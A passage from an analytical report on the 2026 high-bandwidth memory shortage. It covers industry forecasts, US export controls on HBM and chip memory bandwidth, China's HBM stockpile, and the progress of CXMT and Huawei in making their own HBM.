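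The separation isn't complete. Many SSDs contain some DRAM, and growing SSD demand has added to demand for older kinds of DRAM. Memory makers can also switch cleanroom space between products, and TrendForce reports that the big three are doing so to make more DRAM.

### New factories and the view to 2030

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are getting most of their extra output in 2026 and 2027 from newer manufacturing processes in existing factories. They are also buying cleanrooms from other companies. TrendForce expects new factories to add little before 2028.

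SK hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) in 2026, up from about 30 trillion (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). A $13 billion complex it announced in 2026 will not start operating until 2030 (24tv.ua, *SK Hynix сказали, коли закінчиться дефіцит оперативної пам’яті*). Samsung wants to open its first factory in Yongin, south of Seoul, in 2029, a year or two earlier than planned. Micron is aiming for a share of the HBM market close to its share of the whole DRAM market. Its customers are paying early for supply, and Silicon Almanac lists Micron's long-term customer contract liabilities at $12.9 billion in September 2026, up from $142 million a year earlier.

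SK hynix forecasts a shortage through 2030 because the newest manufacturing processes are difficult and factories take years to build (TechRadar's *Memory crisis could last until 2030 warns SK Hynix* (2026)). In July its chief executive said the crunch would peak in 2027 (TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026)). The company has long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, which supports the forecast for those years. The evidence for later years is thinner, and SK hynix, whose operating margin is about 80%, benefits when customers fear a long shortage and sign early. Samsung has said only that the shortage will last until at least 2028.

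Omdia's Bruce Bateman, by contrast, expects new factories to change the market in 2028 and 2029, and HBM prices to fall in 2030 (황 (2026), in *옴디아 "HBM 가격 2030년 하락 전환⋯신규 팹이 변수*). Both forecasts could be right if supply stays short of demand but the gap narrows.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Main reason or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Micron, December 2024 | HBM revenue of $64 billion in 2028 | Fourfold growth from 2024 |
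| Micron, December 2025 | HBM revenue of about $100 billion in 2028 | Growth from about $35 billion in 2025 |
| TrendForce, June 2026 | HBM at about 30% of DRAM wafers and 13% of bits in 2027 | More Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs, with more HBM per Nvidia GPU |
| Omdia, July 2026 | HBM prices fall in 2030 | New factories in 2028–29 |
| KB Securities, October 2026 | Samsung's HBM prices more than double in 2027 | Move to HBM4 and tight DRAM supply |
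| SK hynix, October 2026 | Memory demand exceeds supply through 2030 | Slow construction and growing AI use |
| Counterpoint, November 2026 | Ordinary DRAM prices stabilise around mid-2027 | Smaller increases from early 2027 |
| TrendForce, November 2026 | DRAM revenue of $1.15 trillion in 2027, up 69% | Supply still tight, but prices possibly flat by the second half |

None of these forecasts gives HBM's share of all AI accelerator memory or a figure for inference chips without HBM. TrendForce's wafer shares depend on chips that all use HBM. SK hynix comes closest to discussing substitution. *SK hynix projects AI infrastructure performance to grow 20-fold by 2030* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that the company expects KV caches to spread across HBM, ordinary DRAM and SSDs. SK hynix treats the other memories as additions to HBM, and its plans also include high-bandwidth flash and 3D-stacked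 DRAM.

HBM revenue could reach Micron's $100 billion forecast early. Bernstein's third-quarter estimates for Samsung and SK hynix imply total HBM revenue of about $20 billion in the quarter, assuming Micron has 18% of the market. Even if revenue for all of 2026 were only $60 billion, TrendForce's 122% price increase would raise it to about $133 billion in 2027 with no growth in the gigabytes sold. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to how much AI computing uses HBM in these years, and wafer and bit shares are better.

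### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts made during this boom have mostly been too low. Micron's estimate of the 2025 HBM market rose from more than $25 billion in September 2024 to more than $30 billion in December and $35 billion by March 2025. In February 2026, TrendForce forecast total memory revenue of $551.6 billion for the year (Evertiq, *AI boom set to push memory revenues far beyond foundry market*, 2026). TrendForce's November figures for 2027 imply about $1 trillion for 2026, nearly twice the February forecast.

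Forecasts of how much HBM each chip would carry have instead been too high. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra to have 1 TB. By June 2026 TrendForce put it at 384 GB, and the shorter stacks would cut that to 256 GB. The 1 TB figure may count more processor dies as one GPU, but buyers are clearly economising on HBM.

The industry's forecasts are furthest off when a boom ends. In November 2018 WSTS, the chipmakers' statistics body, forecast that memory revenue would fall 0.3% in 2019, but it fell 32.6%. Investors worry about a repeat, and in late October 2026 SK hynix's shares were more than 50% below their mid-year peak. In The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026), the analyst Laila Khawaja of Gavekal Technologies describes the risk that AI demand slows after new capacity opens. The big three could then switch HBM capacity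 back to ordinary DRAM, where they would face stronger competition from China's CXMT.

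## The US controls on HBM and on memory bandwidth

Chinese buyers face legal limits as well as a shortage. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of HBM, and of tools for making it, to China. The following April, the US government began to require licences for chips with high memory bandwidth, whatever type of DRAM they use. The December rule does not cover GDDR or LPDDR, but the April requirement can cover finished chips that use them.

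### What counts as HBM

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines HBM by its bandwidth density, a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. The threshold in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) is 2 GB/s per square millimetre, and BIS notes that every stack then in production exceeded it. A limit on bandwidth alone would have been easier to avoid, because a chipmaker could have used a larger number of smaller stacks.

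An HBM stack covers very roughly 100 square millimetres, so the limit is about 200 GB/s per stack. HBM2, from 2016, runs at up to 307 GB/s, and HBM4 runs at ten times the limit. A GDDR7 chip delivers at most about 128 GB/s from a package of about 170 square millimetres, or 0.75 GB/s per square millimetre, and LPDDR delivers even less for its area. The HBM rule therefore doesn't stop Samsung or Micron from selling GDDR7 and LPDDR to Chinese chip designers, although other rules restrict sales to blacklisted companies such as Huawei.

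The definition covers any stand-alone DRAM above the threshold, whether or not it follows a JEDEC standard. That includes SPHBM4, the version of HBM4 with cheaper packaging. High-bandwidth flash is a less clear case. Its target speed is far above the threshold, but BIS wrote its technical note about DRAM and didn't mention flash.

### Korean stacks and finished chips

SK hynix and Samsung make their HBM largely outside the United States. BIS controls exports of it through a foreign direct product rule, which gives the agency authority over certain foreign goods made with US technology, software or tools. A Korean company therefore needs a US licence to send HBM covered by the rule to China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS normally refuses, but it favours applications to supply companies that operate in those countries but have their headquarters and ultimate parents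 elsewhere. The seller also needs a licence to deliver to a third country if it knows that the buyer has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by taking delivery there.

The HBM rule stops applying once a packaging firm has joined the memory to a processor. BIS then treats the package as a computing chip and applies separate limits, based mainly on computing speed. This exclusion applies only if the package's main function is processing, so HBM on a simple interface die still counts as HBM. Similarly, the HBM rule would cover 3D-stacked DRAM bought as a separate stack above the density threshold, but DRAM bonded to a processor would count as part of that processor.

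BIS also created an exception for slower HBM, below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. At 100 square millimetres per stack, HBM2 would qualify but HBM2E would not. The seller must come from the United States or an allied country, the chip's designer must buy the HBM directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging site. If a Chinese firm does the packaging, it must send the finished chips back so that the seller can count the stacks. If more than 1% are missing, the seller must resolve the discrepancy before shipping anything more to that customer or site. The finished chips must also stay below the limits for advanced AI chips, so the exception is of little use for building a rival to Nvidia's products.

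To give the industry time to adjust, BIS issued a temporary licence for some HBM that passes through China on its way into other products. The licence is set to expire on 31 December 2026.

### Tools for making HBM

China could get around the limits on buying HBM by making its own, so BIS also restricted the equipment needed to make it. One control covers machines that etch the deep holes for through-silicon vias. It applies to machines that etch silicon faster than 7 micrometres per minute, keep the depth uniform to within 2% across the wafer, and make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. Another control covers machines that thin the back of the wafer until the vias are exposed. Sellers need a licence to send either kind of machine to any buyer in China.

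BIS treated some other tools more leniently, including machines that etch the tiny capacitors in DRAM cells, because factories also use them for older chips. It aimed the controls on these tools at particular companies and uses instead of imposing a countrywide licence requirement.

The agency also changed its definition of advanced DRAM, which determines which Chinese memory factories face strict limits on equipment. The old definition covered feature sizes of 18 nanometres or less, and a company could avoid it while still raising density through tighter cell layouts or stacked dies. DRAM now counts as advanced if its cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre of footprint. Even an 8 GB stack of old dies would hold about 0.64 gigabits per square millimetre, so the new definition covers nearly any factory making HBM. It also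 covers DDR, LPDDR and GDDR if their cells are small or dense enough.

Foreign toolmakers are harder to control. BIS claimed authority over foreign-made tools that merely contain a chip made with US technology, and it tells sellers to presume that any chip qualifies. But it exempted companies in countries with similar controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. AI Frontiers reports that Dutch and Japanese firms can still sell China older immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers. With repeated exposures, these machines can make more advanced dies than they were designed for, though more slowly and with more defects.

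The rule also leaves out tools for hybrid bonding, which joins dies directly and makes a stack shorter. Manufacturers will probably need hybrid bonding for future generations of HBM.

### The stockpile

The BIS rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but sellers did not have to comply with its HBM controls until 31 December, which gave Chinese companies time to buy. Shipments already under way on 6 January could still arrive until 3 February. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies bought 7 million Samsung stacks in the month before compliance began. Huawei and Baidu had already bought 6 million during the nine months when the US government was signalling that controls were coming.

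The 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which use eight each, if packaging ruins none of the chips. If only 70% of the finished chips worked, the yield AI Frontiers assumes for chips using Chinese HBM, the stockpile would supply about 1.1 million. AI Frontiers likens the 910C's memory bandwidth to that of an Nvidia H100. On that basis, 1.6 million 910Cs would have as much memory bandwidth as about 280,000 Rubins.

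Sales figures also point to stockpiling. Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* reports that China provided 20% of Samsung's HBM revenue in 2024, while Chinese AI chips used only about 1% of the world's HBM. If Samsung had 40% of the market, its sales to China would have been about 8% of worldwide HBM sales. Part of the gap may be HBM that factories in China put into foreign companies' products, but much of it probably went into storage.

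Some HBM has also reached China through diversion since the rule began, and AI Frontiers expects more attempts because foreign stacks are faster and more plentiful than Chinese ones. How long China's stockpile lasts depends partly on how much HBM it can make itself.

### Counting bandwidth from any DRAM

The December rule did not cover finished chips with modest computing speed and fast memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for China, was one such chip. Its HBM had a bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s, which made the chip good at decode despite its slow arithmetic.

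On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that achieved the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for H20 stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed (Nvidia, 2025).

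Nvidia's filing contains no numbers. The best-known figures come from Intel, which told its customers that chips needed a licence if they reached 1,400 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of input and output, or 1,700 GB/s combined (TrendForce (2025), relaying Reuters and the Financial Times). Official texts from Congress, including Senate bill S.4456 (U.S. Congress), later used the same three figures. The match makes Intel's numbers credible, although a bill is not the licence requirement itself. Read literally, Nvidia's description might suggest a limit near the H20's 4,000 GB/s, but the cards Nvidia later designed for China fit Intel's lower limits.

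DRAM bandwidth here means the total bandwidth between a chip and its DRAM, including HBM, GDDR and LPDDR. The table compares hardware from earlier in this report with the 1,400 GB/s figure. It covers only memory bandwidth, and several of these chips would need a licence for other reasons.

| Chip | Main memory | DRAM bandwidth | Reaches 1,400 GB/s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | HBM4 | 19,200 GB/s | Yes |
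| Qualcomm AI200 | LPDDR5X | about 7,400 GB/s per card | Yes, unless several processors share it |
| Rubin CPX (2025 design) | GDDR7 | 2,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | GDDR7 | 1,792 GB/s | Yes |
| Apple M5 Ultra | LPDDR5X | 1,200 GB/s | No |
| Intel Crescent Island | LPDDR5X | 684–856 GB/s | No |
| Nvidia Groq 3 | SRAM | little or none in decode | No |

The bandwidth test doesn't cover SRAM, which isn't DRAM, but the limits on computing speed can still apply. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. Groq 3 does 1,230 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 9,840.

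### Nvidia's GDDR card for China

Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX 6000D, used GDDR7 instead of HBM. Press reports gave its bandwidth as 1,398 GB/s, 2 GB/s below the limit. A teardown suggested 1,570 GB/s, which would have exceeded it.

The two numbers may describe the same hardware running at different speeds. A card with 448 data lines, or 14 GDDR7 chips, would reach 1,568 GB/s at 28 gigabits per second per line, a normal rating for GDDR7, and 1,398 GB/s at just under 25. This is an inference, because Nvidia has not published full specifications. But a company trying to sell without a licence had good reason to run the memory slightly slower, so the lower figure is more likely to be the card's actual speed.

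The combined limit of 1,700 GB/s also restricted the 6000D's links to other chips. The card's 1,398 GB/s of memory bandwidth left only about 300 GB/s for these links. Nvidia's NVLink provides about 900 GB/s, so the card had to use slower PCIe links.

Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* gives a price of about $7,000 per card and cites procurement sources who described demand as tepid. Matching the memory bandwidth of five Rubins would take 69 of these cards, which would cost about $480,000 before servers and networking. The five Rubins would cost a little under $400,000 installed, at the price estimated earlier.

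Chinese buyers couldn't legally buy Rubins, so their other alternatives to the 6000D mattered more. Grey-market RTX 5090s cost about $3,500, half the price of the 6000D, and had 28% more bandwidth. Some sellers had refitted them with up to 128 GB of memory. Buyers were also waiting for the H20 and the B30A. According to Fortune (2025), Washington had signalled in July that it might allow the H20 again. The B30A was a proposed Nvidia chip with 144 GB of HBM3E, and Tom's Hardware reports that it promised up to six times the H20's performance for twice the price.

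Then Beijing told China's largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware suggests that the ban may have been the real reason for the weak demand, since buyers could have known about it before the press did. The 6000D's failure is therefore poor evidence that GDDR can't do useful AI work. The 5090 that undercut it also uses GDDR7, so those buyers were choosing a cheaper, faster GDDR card. The clearest lesson is that a card designed to stay just under the limit cost twice as much as a better one on the grey market, and had no fast links to make up for it.

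### Selling the H200

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much more powerful chip, the H200, to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government (JD Supra). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its policy on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now decides case by case on exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, instead of normally refusing them. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, falls below both limits, as does AMD's MI325X.

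BIS still normally refuses to license sales of HBM stacks to Chinese companies, but each H200 sold to them contains six. One H200 has as much memory bandwidth as 3.4 RTX 6000Ds. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)). Supporters of the policy also hope that Chinese companies with access to US chips will buy fewer from Huawei.

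The conditions cap shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers in the United States, so China can get at most a third of the two countries' combined total. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment before export. The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must list remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. Exports that don't start in the United States still face a presumption of denial.

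Exporters also have to certify that the sales won't delay any order for advanced chips from US customers. The House Select Committee on China (2026) warned the Commerce Department that the DRAM shortage might make this impossible. The objection is reasonable, because HBM makers can't meet all the demand, and a stack that Nvidia puts in an H200 for China can't go into a chip for an American buyer. BIS's separate condition on factory capacity mentions only foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, so the rules cover memory mainly through the promise not to delay US orders.

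By late 2026 the policy had not ended the GPU shortage that led Chinese cloud companies to cut their SSD orders. Beijing's restrictions on buying Nvidia chips may have contributed to the shortage as much as US licensing did.

### Bills and gaps

Several bills would put bandwidth limits into law, so that an administration could not relax them alone.

| Measure | Total DRAM bandwidth | DRAM plus interconnect | Effect |
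|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 requirement, as Intel described it | 1,400 GB/s or more | 1,700 GB/s or more | Licence needed |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Below 6,500 GB/s | No limit | Case-by-case review if TPP is also below 21,000 |
| AI Overwatch Act, draft text | 1,400 GB/s or more | 1,700 GB/s or more | More control for Congress |
| SAFE Chips Act, December 2025 | 4,100 GB/s or more | 5,000 GB/s or more | Exports held to the H20's level |
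| Krishnamoorthi bill | Above 4,100 GB/s | Above 5,100 GB/s | Congress must approve each export |

The U.S. Senate draft of the AI Overwatch Act would cover the H20, although Tom's Hardware says the bill would allow H20 exports without a licence. A House amendment proposed the same figures again in June 2026, so they had not become law by then. Tom's Hardware reports that the SAFE Chips Act would let Nvidia keep selling the H20 and AMD keep selling the MI308. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi's bill, summarised by Capitol Releases, would set nearly the same limits.

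The choice between a limit of 1,400 GB/s and one of 4,100 GB/s matters most for chips without HBM. The RTX 5090 and the original Rubin CPX exceed the lower limit but not the higher one. A designer could also build a card with twice the CPX's bandwidth from GDDR7 alone and stay within the higher limit. The H200 rule allows even more bandwidth. An LPDDR or GDDR card with 6,000 GB/s could qualify for case-by-case review if its computing speed were low enough and it was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.

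All these measures count GDDR and LPDDR only when they are attached to a processor. None would restrict the memory chips when sold separately, as the December 2024 rule restricts HBM. A Chinese company that designs its own processor can therefore buy foreign GDDR7 for it, unless the company is blacklisted. The US bandwidth limits don't apply to a processor that never leaves China.

Proposals on manufacturing tools go further than the bills on finished chips. AI Frontiers recommends extending the controls to hybrid bonding tools, plasma dicing tools that separate dies cleanly from a wafer, and machines that check the alignment of stacked dies. It also wants the Netherlands to stop ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market, from servicing the lithography machines it has already sold to China. Ending that service would affect ordinary DRAM as well as HBM. Dutch and Japanese firms would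 lose sales. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, gets 45% of its revenue from China.

Japanese lobbying helps explain why CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, avoided the harshest US sanctions in 2024. In December 2024 BIS added 140 companies to its Entity List, which makes exports to them subject to licences that are hard to get, but it left out CXMT. The company was instead put on a narrower list that only bars the US defence department from doing business with it. BIS considered adding CXMT to the Entity List in May 2025, but by February 2026 the idea appeared to have been shelved because of trade talks with China.

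The same talks led BIS to suspend its Affiliates Rule for one year in November 2025. The rule would have extended Entity List restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed firms, and its suspension allowed listed firms to keep obtaining controlled technology through subsidiaries abroad. Enforcement is also short of staff and money. The president's budget request would raise BIS's funding by 60%, to $303 million, and a bipartisan bill would pay rewards to people who report smuggling.

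## CXMT and Huawei: China's own HBM

Chinese chip designers have few legal ways left to buy foreign HBM, so they rely on grey-market stacks, the stockpile from 2024 and whatever Chinese factories can make. CXMT is trying to produce HBM3E, and Huawei sells accelerators with memory it says is its own. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume.

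### What makes HBM hard to produce

HBM is built from dense DRAM dies. The recent DRAM process generations are 1x, 1y, 1z, 1α, 1β and 1γ, each with smaller memory cells than the last. In *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, Zakaria (2025) put CXMT at 1z, three generations behind the leaders, and considered 1z good enough for HBM up to HBM3. The hardest parts to print are the contacts that join each cell's transistor to its capacitor and to the line that reads the cell. At the newest generations, manufacturers print some of these contact layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls keep EUV machines out of China.

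Micron made DRAM up to the 1β generation without EUV by using older machines and extra patterning steps, so Zakaria expects CXMT to reach 1β too. At 1γ, he expects CXMT to get either very poor yields or no usable chips, which would make HBM4E and later generations difficult for China to produce.

The through-silicon vias look easier to make. They are holes 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 micrometres deep, and the Chinese toolmaker AMEC advertises a machine that can make narrower and deeper ones. AMEC may be overstating what the machine can do, but Zakaria doesn't expect this step to hold CXMT back.

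Stacking the dies is harder. SK hynix heats all the dies in a stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound, which carries heat away well but lets thin dies warp. CXMT is reportedly copying this method. SK hynix spent years developing its compound with the Japanese company NAMICS, its exclusive supplier, so CXMT will probably need years of similar work with its own supplier.

The base die becomes a problem for CXMT at HBM4, because SK hynix and Samsung make theirs on advanced logic processes. Zakaria estimates that CXMT would lose about 10% of the bandwidth if it used a DRAM process instead, as Micron did.

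### CXMT's path from HBM2 to HBM3E

In February 2026, AI Frontiers described CXMT as a maker of HBM2, which was then ten years old. CXMT was skipping HBM2E to work on HBM3, which it planned to launch in the first half of the year. That spring, Telepolis' *Chiny bawią się w obiecanki cacanki. Realnego postępu brak* reported that Chinese factories could still manage only short trial runs.

CXMT then moved on to HBM3E. Asianet Newsable's *MU And SNDK's Nascent Rebound Faces A New Test* cites a report by The Information from around the start of September that CXMT was making small quantities and planned to expand production in 2027. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon were testing the memory with their processors.

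On 28 October, Reuters reported in an article published by The Standard that two people familiar with the matter put CXMT's yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. One of them said that the memory performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. That means its bandwidth is closer to 819 GB/s per stack than to 1,254 GB/s, according to the table of HBM generations. CXMT had also sent customers a second version with changes meant to raise the yield, and expected to start limited production within two months.

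These figures come from anonymous sources, and CXMT did not comment. A month later, Downing still described HBM3E as in risk production, the trial stage before volume manufacturing.

### What low yield costs

The cost of a usable stack is the cost of making one stack divided by the yield. The table assumes that CXMT and SK hynix spend the same on each stack they start.

| Yield | Stacks started per usable stack | Cost per usable stack (SK hynix = 1) |
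|---|---|---|
| 70% (SK hynix) | 1.4 | 1 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 5 | 3.5 |

CXMT also gets less memory from each wafer. The bank Macquarie estimates that CXMT's ordinary DRAM process produces about 65% as much memory per wafer as the leading processes, according to the Korea Times. If that applied to HBM too, and wafers were the only cost, a usable gigabyte would cost CXMT 3.6 to 5.4 times what it costs SK hynix.

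HBM sold for about $13 per gigabyte on average in 2026. If SK hynix spent half of that on production, CXMT's cost would be about $23 to $35 per gigabyte. Chinese buyers reportedly pay several times the normal price for grey-market HBM, so CXMT could still find customers.

CXMT would profit more from using its wafers for ordinary DRAM, though. The leading companies get about a third as many gigabytes from an HBM wafer as from an ordinary one. At its yields, CXMT would get between a seventh and a tenth as many. Its HBM would have to sell for roughly $70 to $105 per gigabyte to earn as much per wafer as ordinary DRAM at $10. This helps explain why CXMT listed no HBM project in its share prospectus, as Downing reports. It also helps explain why the analyst Laila Khawaja told The Korea Times that the company could not yet mass-produce HBM profitably. Beijing's push for domestic AI chips gives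 CXMT a reason to continue with HBM anyway.

Yields could improve quickly. If every loss came from bonding the eight dies, a 25% yield would mean each bond worked 84% of the time. Raising that to 92% would double the yield to about 51%.

### Huawei's HiBL and HiZQ

In September 2025, Huawei announced two HBM designs for its Ascend 950 accelerators. The cheaper design, HiBL 1.0, is for the 950PR, which handles prefill and recommendation systems. The faster one, HiZQ 2.0, is for the 950DT, which handles decode and training. The announced specifications below come from OhmyNews' *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'* and unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026).

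| Chip | HBM capacity | Bandwidth | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | On sale since early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | In service since September 2026 |
| Ascend 960DT | up to 288 GB | up to 9.6 TB/s | Planned for the first quarter of 2027 |
| Ascend 960PR | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | Planned for the third quarter of 2027 |

The 950PR fell short of its announced figures. TrendForce reports that it launched with 112 GB of memory and the card built on it has 1.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

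Ten 950DTs could hold the reference workload and give each of the 100 users up to 29 tokens per second, compared with 70 on five Rubins. DeepSeek's smaller V4.1-Flash would need only four 950DTs and give each user about 35. Better model design therefore partly makes up for Huawei's disadvantage in memory.

Huawei has not said who makes its HBM. AI Frontiers suggests that CXMT might make most of it, or that Huawei might make it with partners. Huawei still depends on Korean memory as well. unwire.hk relays reports that the 960DT will use a substantial share of Samsung and SK hynix HBM, and that Huawei has told some customers this. The chip's specifications also suggest Korean memory. If the 960DT has eight stacks, each must deliver 1.2 TB/s, which is HBM3E speed. At HBM3 speed, it would need twelve stacks.

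Huawei is also working on a more unusual design, which it will present at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027. The paper's title, reported in Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026), describes a stack of five wafers joined by hybrid bonding, with built-in memory controllers and 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4. This approach may suit a Chinese manufacturer because US controls don't cover hybrid bonding tools.

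The design also has a yield risk. A factory that bonds whole wafers can't remove the bad dies first, and if 85% of the dies on each wafer work, only 44% of five-layer stacks will have no bad die. Spare circuits could make some of the rest usable. Huawei has published no yield, manufacturer or production date for it.

The 950DT clusters known to be running are small. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* describes two. One opened in Shanghai in September with room for 1,024 accelerators. The other opened in the southern city of Shantou in November and serves overseas customers. The Shantou project cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million), which would buy at most 4,000 cards at recent prices.

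Planned deployments are far larger. DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of the chips in Inner Mongolia. Huawei plans to build a computing system from them called the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, and Converge Digest reports that each one would use more than 520,000.

### How many chips Chinese HBM could supply

AI Frontiers estimated in February that Chinese companies could make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, mostly HBM3, enough for about 600,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. It assumed eight stacks per chip and that 70% of the packaged chips would work. The result follows only if "dies" means stacks (7 million / 8 × 0.7 is about 610,000). Seven million individual dies would make 875,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for about 77,000 chips.

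Even 600,000 chips with the H100's bandwidth would have only about as much total bandwidth as 105,000 Rubins. Seven million stacks in 2026 now looks out of reach unless Huawei has a large unreported source, because CXMT expected to begin even limited HBM3E production only near the end of the year.

CXMT had enough wafers for HBM. Playtech's *China își dezvoltă rapid industria semiconductorilor* reports that CXMT runs three factories, each with a capacity of about 100,000 wafers a month, and OhmyNews reports that the company planned to give HBM 20% of its 2026 DRAM capacity. A wafer has room for very roughly 600 HBM dies, or 75 stacks of eight. At a 25% yield, making 7 million stacks in a year would take about 31,000 wafers a month, about half of what CXMT planned for HBM.

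Morgan Stanley forecasts that CXMT's total capacity could reach 500,000 wafers a month by 2028. The next table converts shares of that capacity into chips, again assuming eight stacks per chip and that 70% of packaged chips work. The yields and wafer shares are illustrative.

| Scenario | HBM wafers per month | Yield | Usable stacks | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last two months of 2026 | 10,000 | 25% | 0.4 million | 33,000 |
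| 2027 | 20,000 | 30% | 5.4 million | 470,000 |
| 2028, yield still low | 50,000 | 30% | 13.5 million | 1.2 million |
| 2028, better yield | 50,000 | 50% | 22.5 million | 2.0 million |
| 2028, better yield and more wafers | 100,000 | 50% | 45 million | 3.9 million |

These figures are probably too high, because CXMT's dies may be larger than those of the leading memory makers. They also count only memory, and China has trouble making enough advanced processors too. In the 2027 scenario, a year's output would not quite fill one Atlas 950 SuperCluster. But by 2028, Chinese HBM could support more than a million chips a year, even without much improvement in yield.

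A lack of equipment may stop CXMT from getting that far. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that the company has probably bought enough tools to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, after which it will struggle to raise output or move to newer generations of it.

### Chinese AI chips get dearer

The shortage has already pushed up prices. In September, Reuters reported that the price of Huawei's 950DT had risen 20% to 50% in two months (republished in Mint as *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*). The table gives the figures from Reuters' sources.

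| Chip | Earlier price | Price in September 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 170,000–210,000 yuan (July, calculated) | above 250,000 yuan | 20–50% |
| Cambricon 690 | not given | not given | 20–30% since July |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 yuan (January) | above 80,000 yuan | about 30% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 90,000 yuan (January) | above 110,000 yuan | about 20% |

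Two smaller designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, raised prices by amounts similar to Cambricon's. Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had issued no news of a price rise, according to Wallstreetcn's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*.

Reuters' sources blamed Huawei's price increase on the cost of HBM. For the 950DT, the increase is about $43 to $87 for each of its 144 GB of memory, three to seven times the average world price of HBM. Grey-market HBM prices might explain that, but Huawei may also be charging more because customers have few alternatives. Iluvatar CoreX, for example, doubled its planned 2026 shipments to ByteDance, TikTok's developer, to 100,000 chips, and gave up some chips it had set aside for its own use.

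At about $37,500, a 950DT costs $9,400 per TB/s of memory bandwidth. A Rubin costs about $4,200 per TB/s, even with installation included.

### What else Chinese memory makers can supply

CXMT is much stronger in ordinary DRAM than in HBM. eTeknix's *CXMT Begins Mass Production of 32 GB DDR5 Memory* reported on 1 December that CXMT was raising production of 32-gigabit DDR5 dies without EUV, probably on a process equivalent to 1β. If so, CXMT has already reached the last generation that Zakaria thought practical with its equipment.

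The dies will go into server modules of up to 192 GB. Sixteen of the fastest modules would give one server processor 3 TB of memory at about 1.6 TB/s, the bandwidth Huawei announced for the 950PR's HBM. On paper, DDR5 could therefore supply enough bandwidth for a similar prefill chip, although sixteen modules take far more space and wiring than a few HBM stacks beside the processor.

CXMT also makes LPDDR5X, and it says it has begun mass production of LPDDR6 for the phone maker Xiaomi. Its product list has no GDDR, according to Downing. GDDR is the most promising substitute for HBM in prefill and pretraining, but Chinese chip designers who want it still have to buy it from Samsung, SK hynix or Micron, and other US rules restrict sales to Huawei.

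CXMT is building DRAM factories in Shanghai and Hefei and discussing finance for another in Beijing. Together they could take its total capacity above 600,000 wafers a month, more than Morgan Stanley expects by 2028. CXMT can pay for much of this itself, since it earned 54.4 billion yuan ($8 billion) in the third quarter.

YMTC, China's main flash maker, ranked third in the world by flash shipments in the second quarter. Its two factories in Wuhan can together process about 200,000 wafers a month. It also makes data-centre SSDs, which can store the caches of paused conversations. Server products brought in almost none of its revenue in 2024, but the research firm Counterpoint expects them to bring in nearly 39% by 2028.

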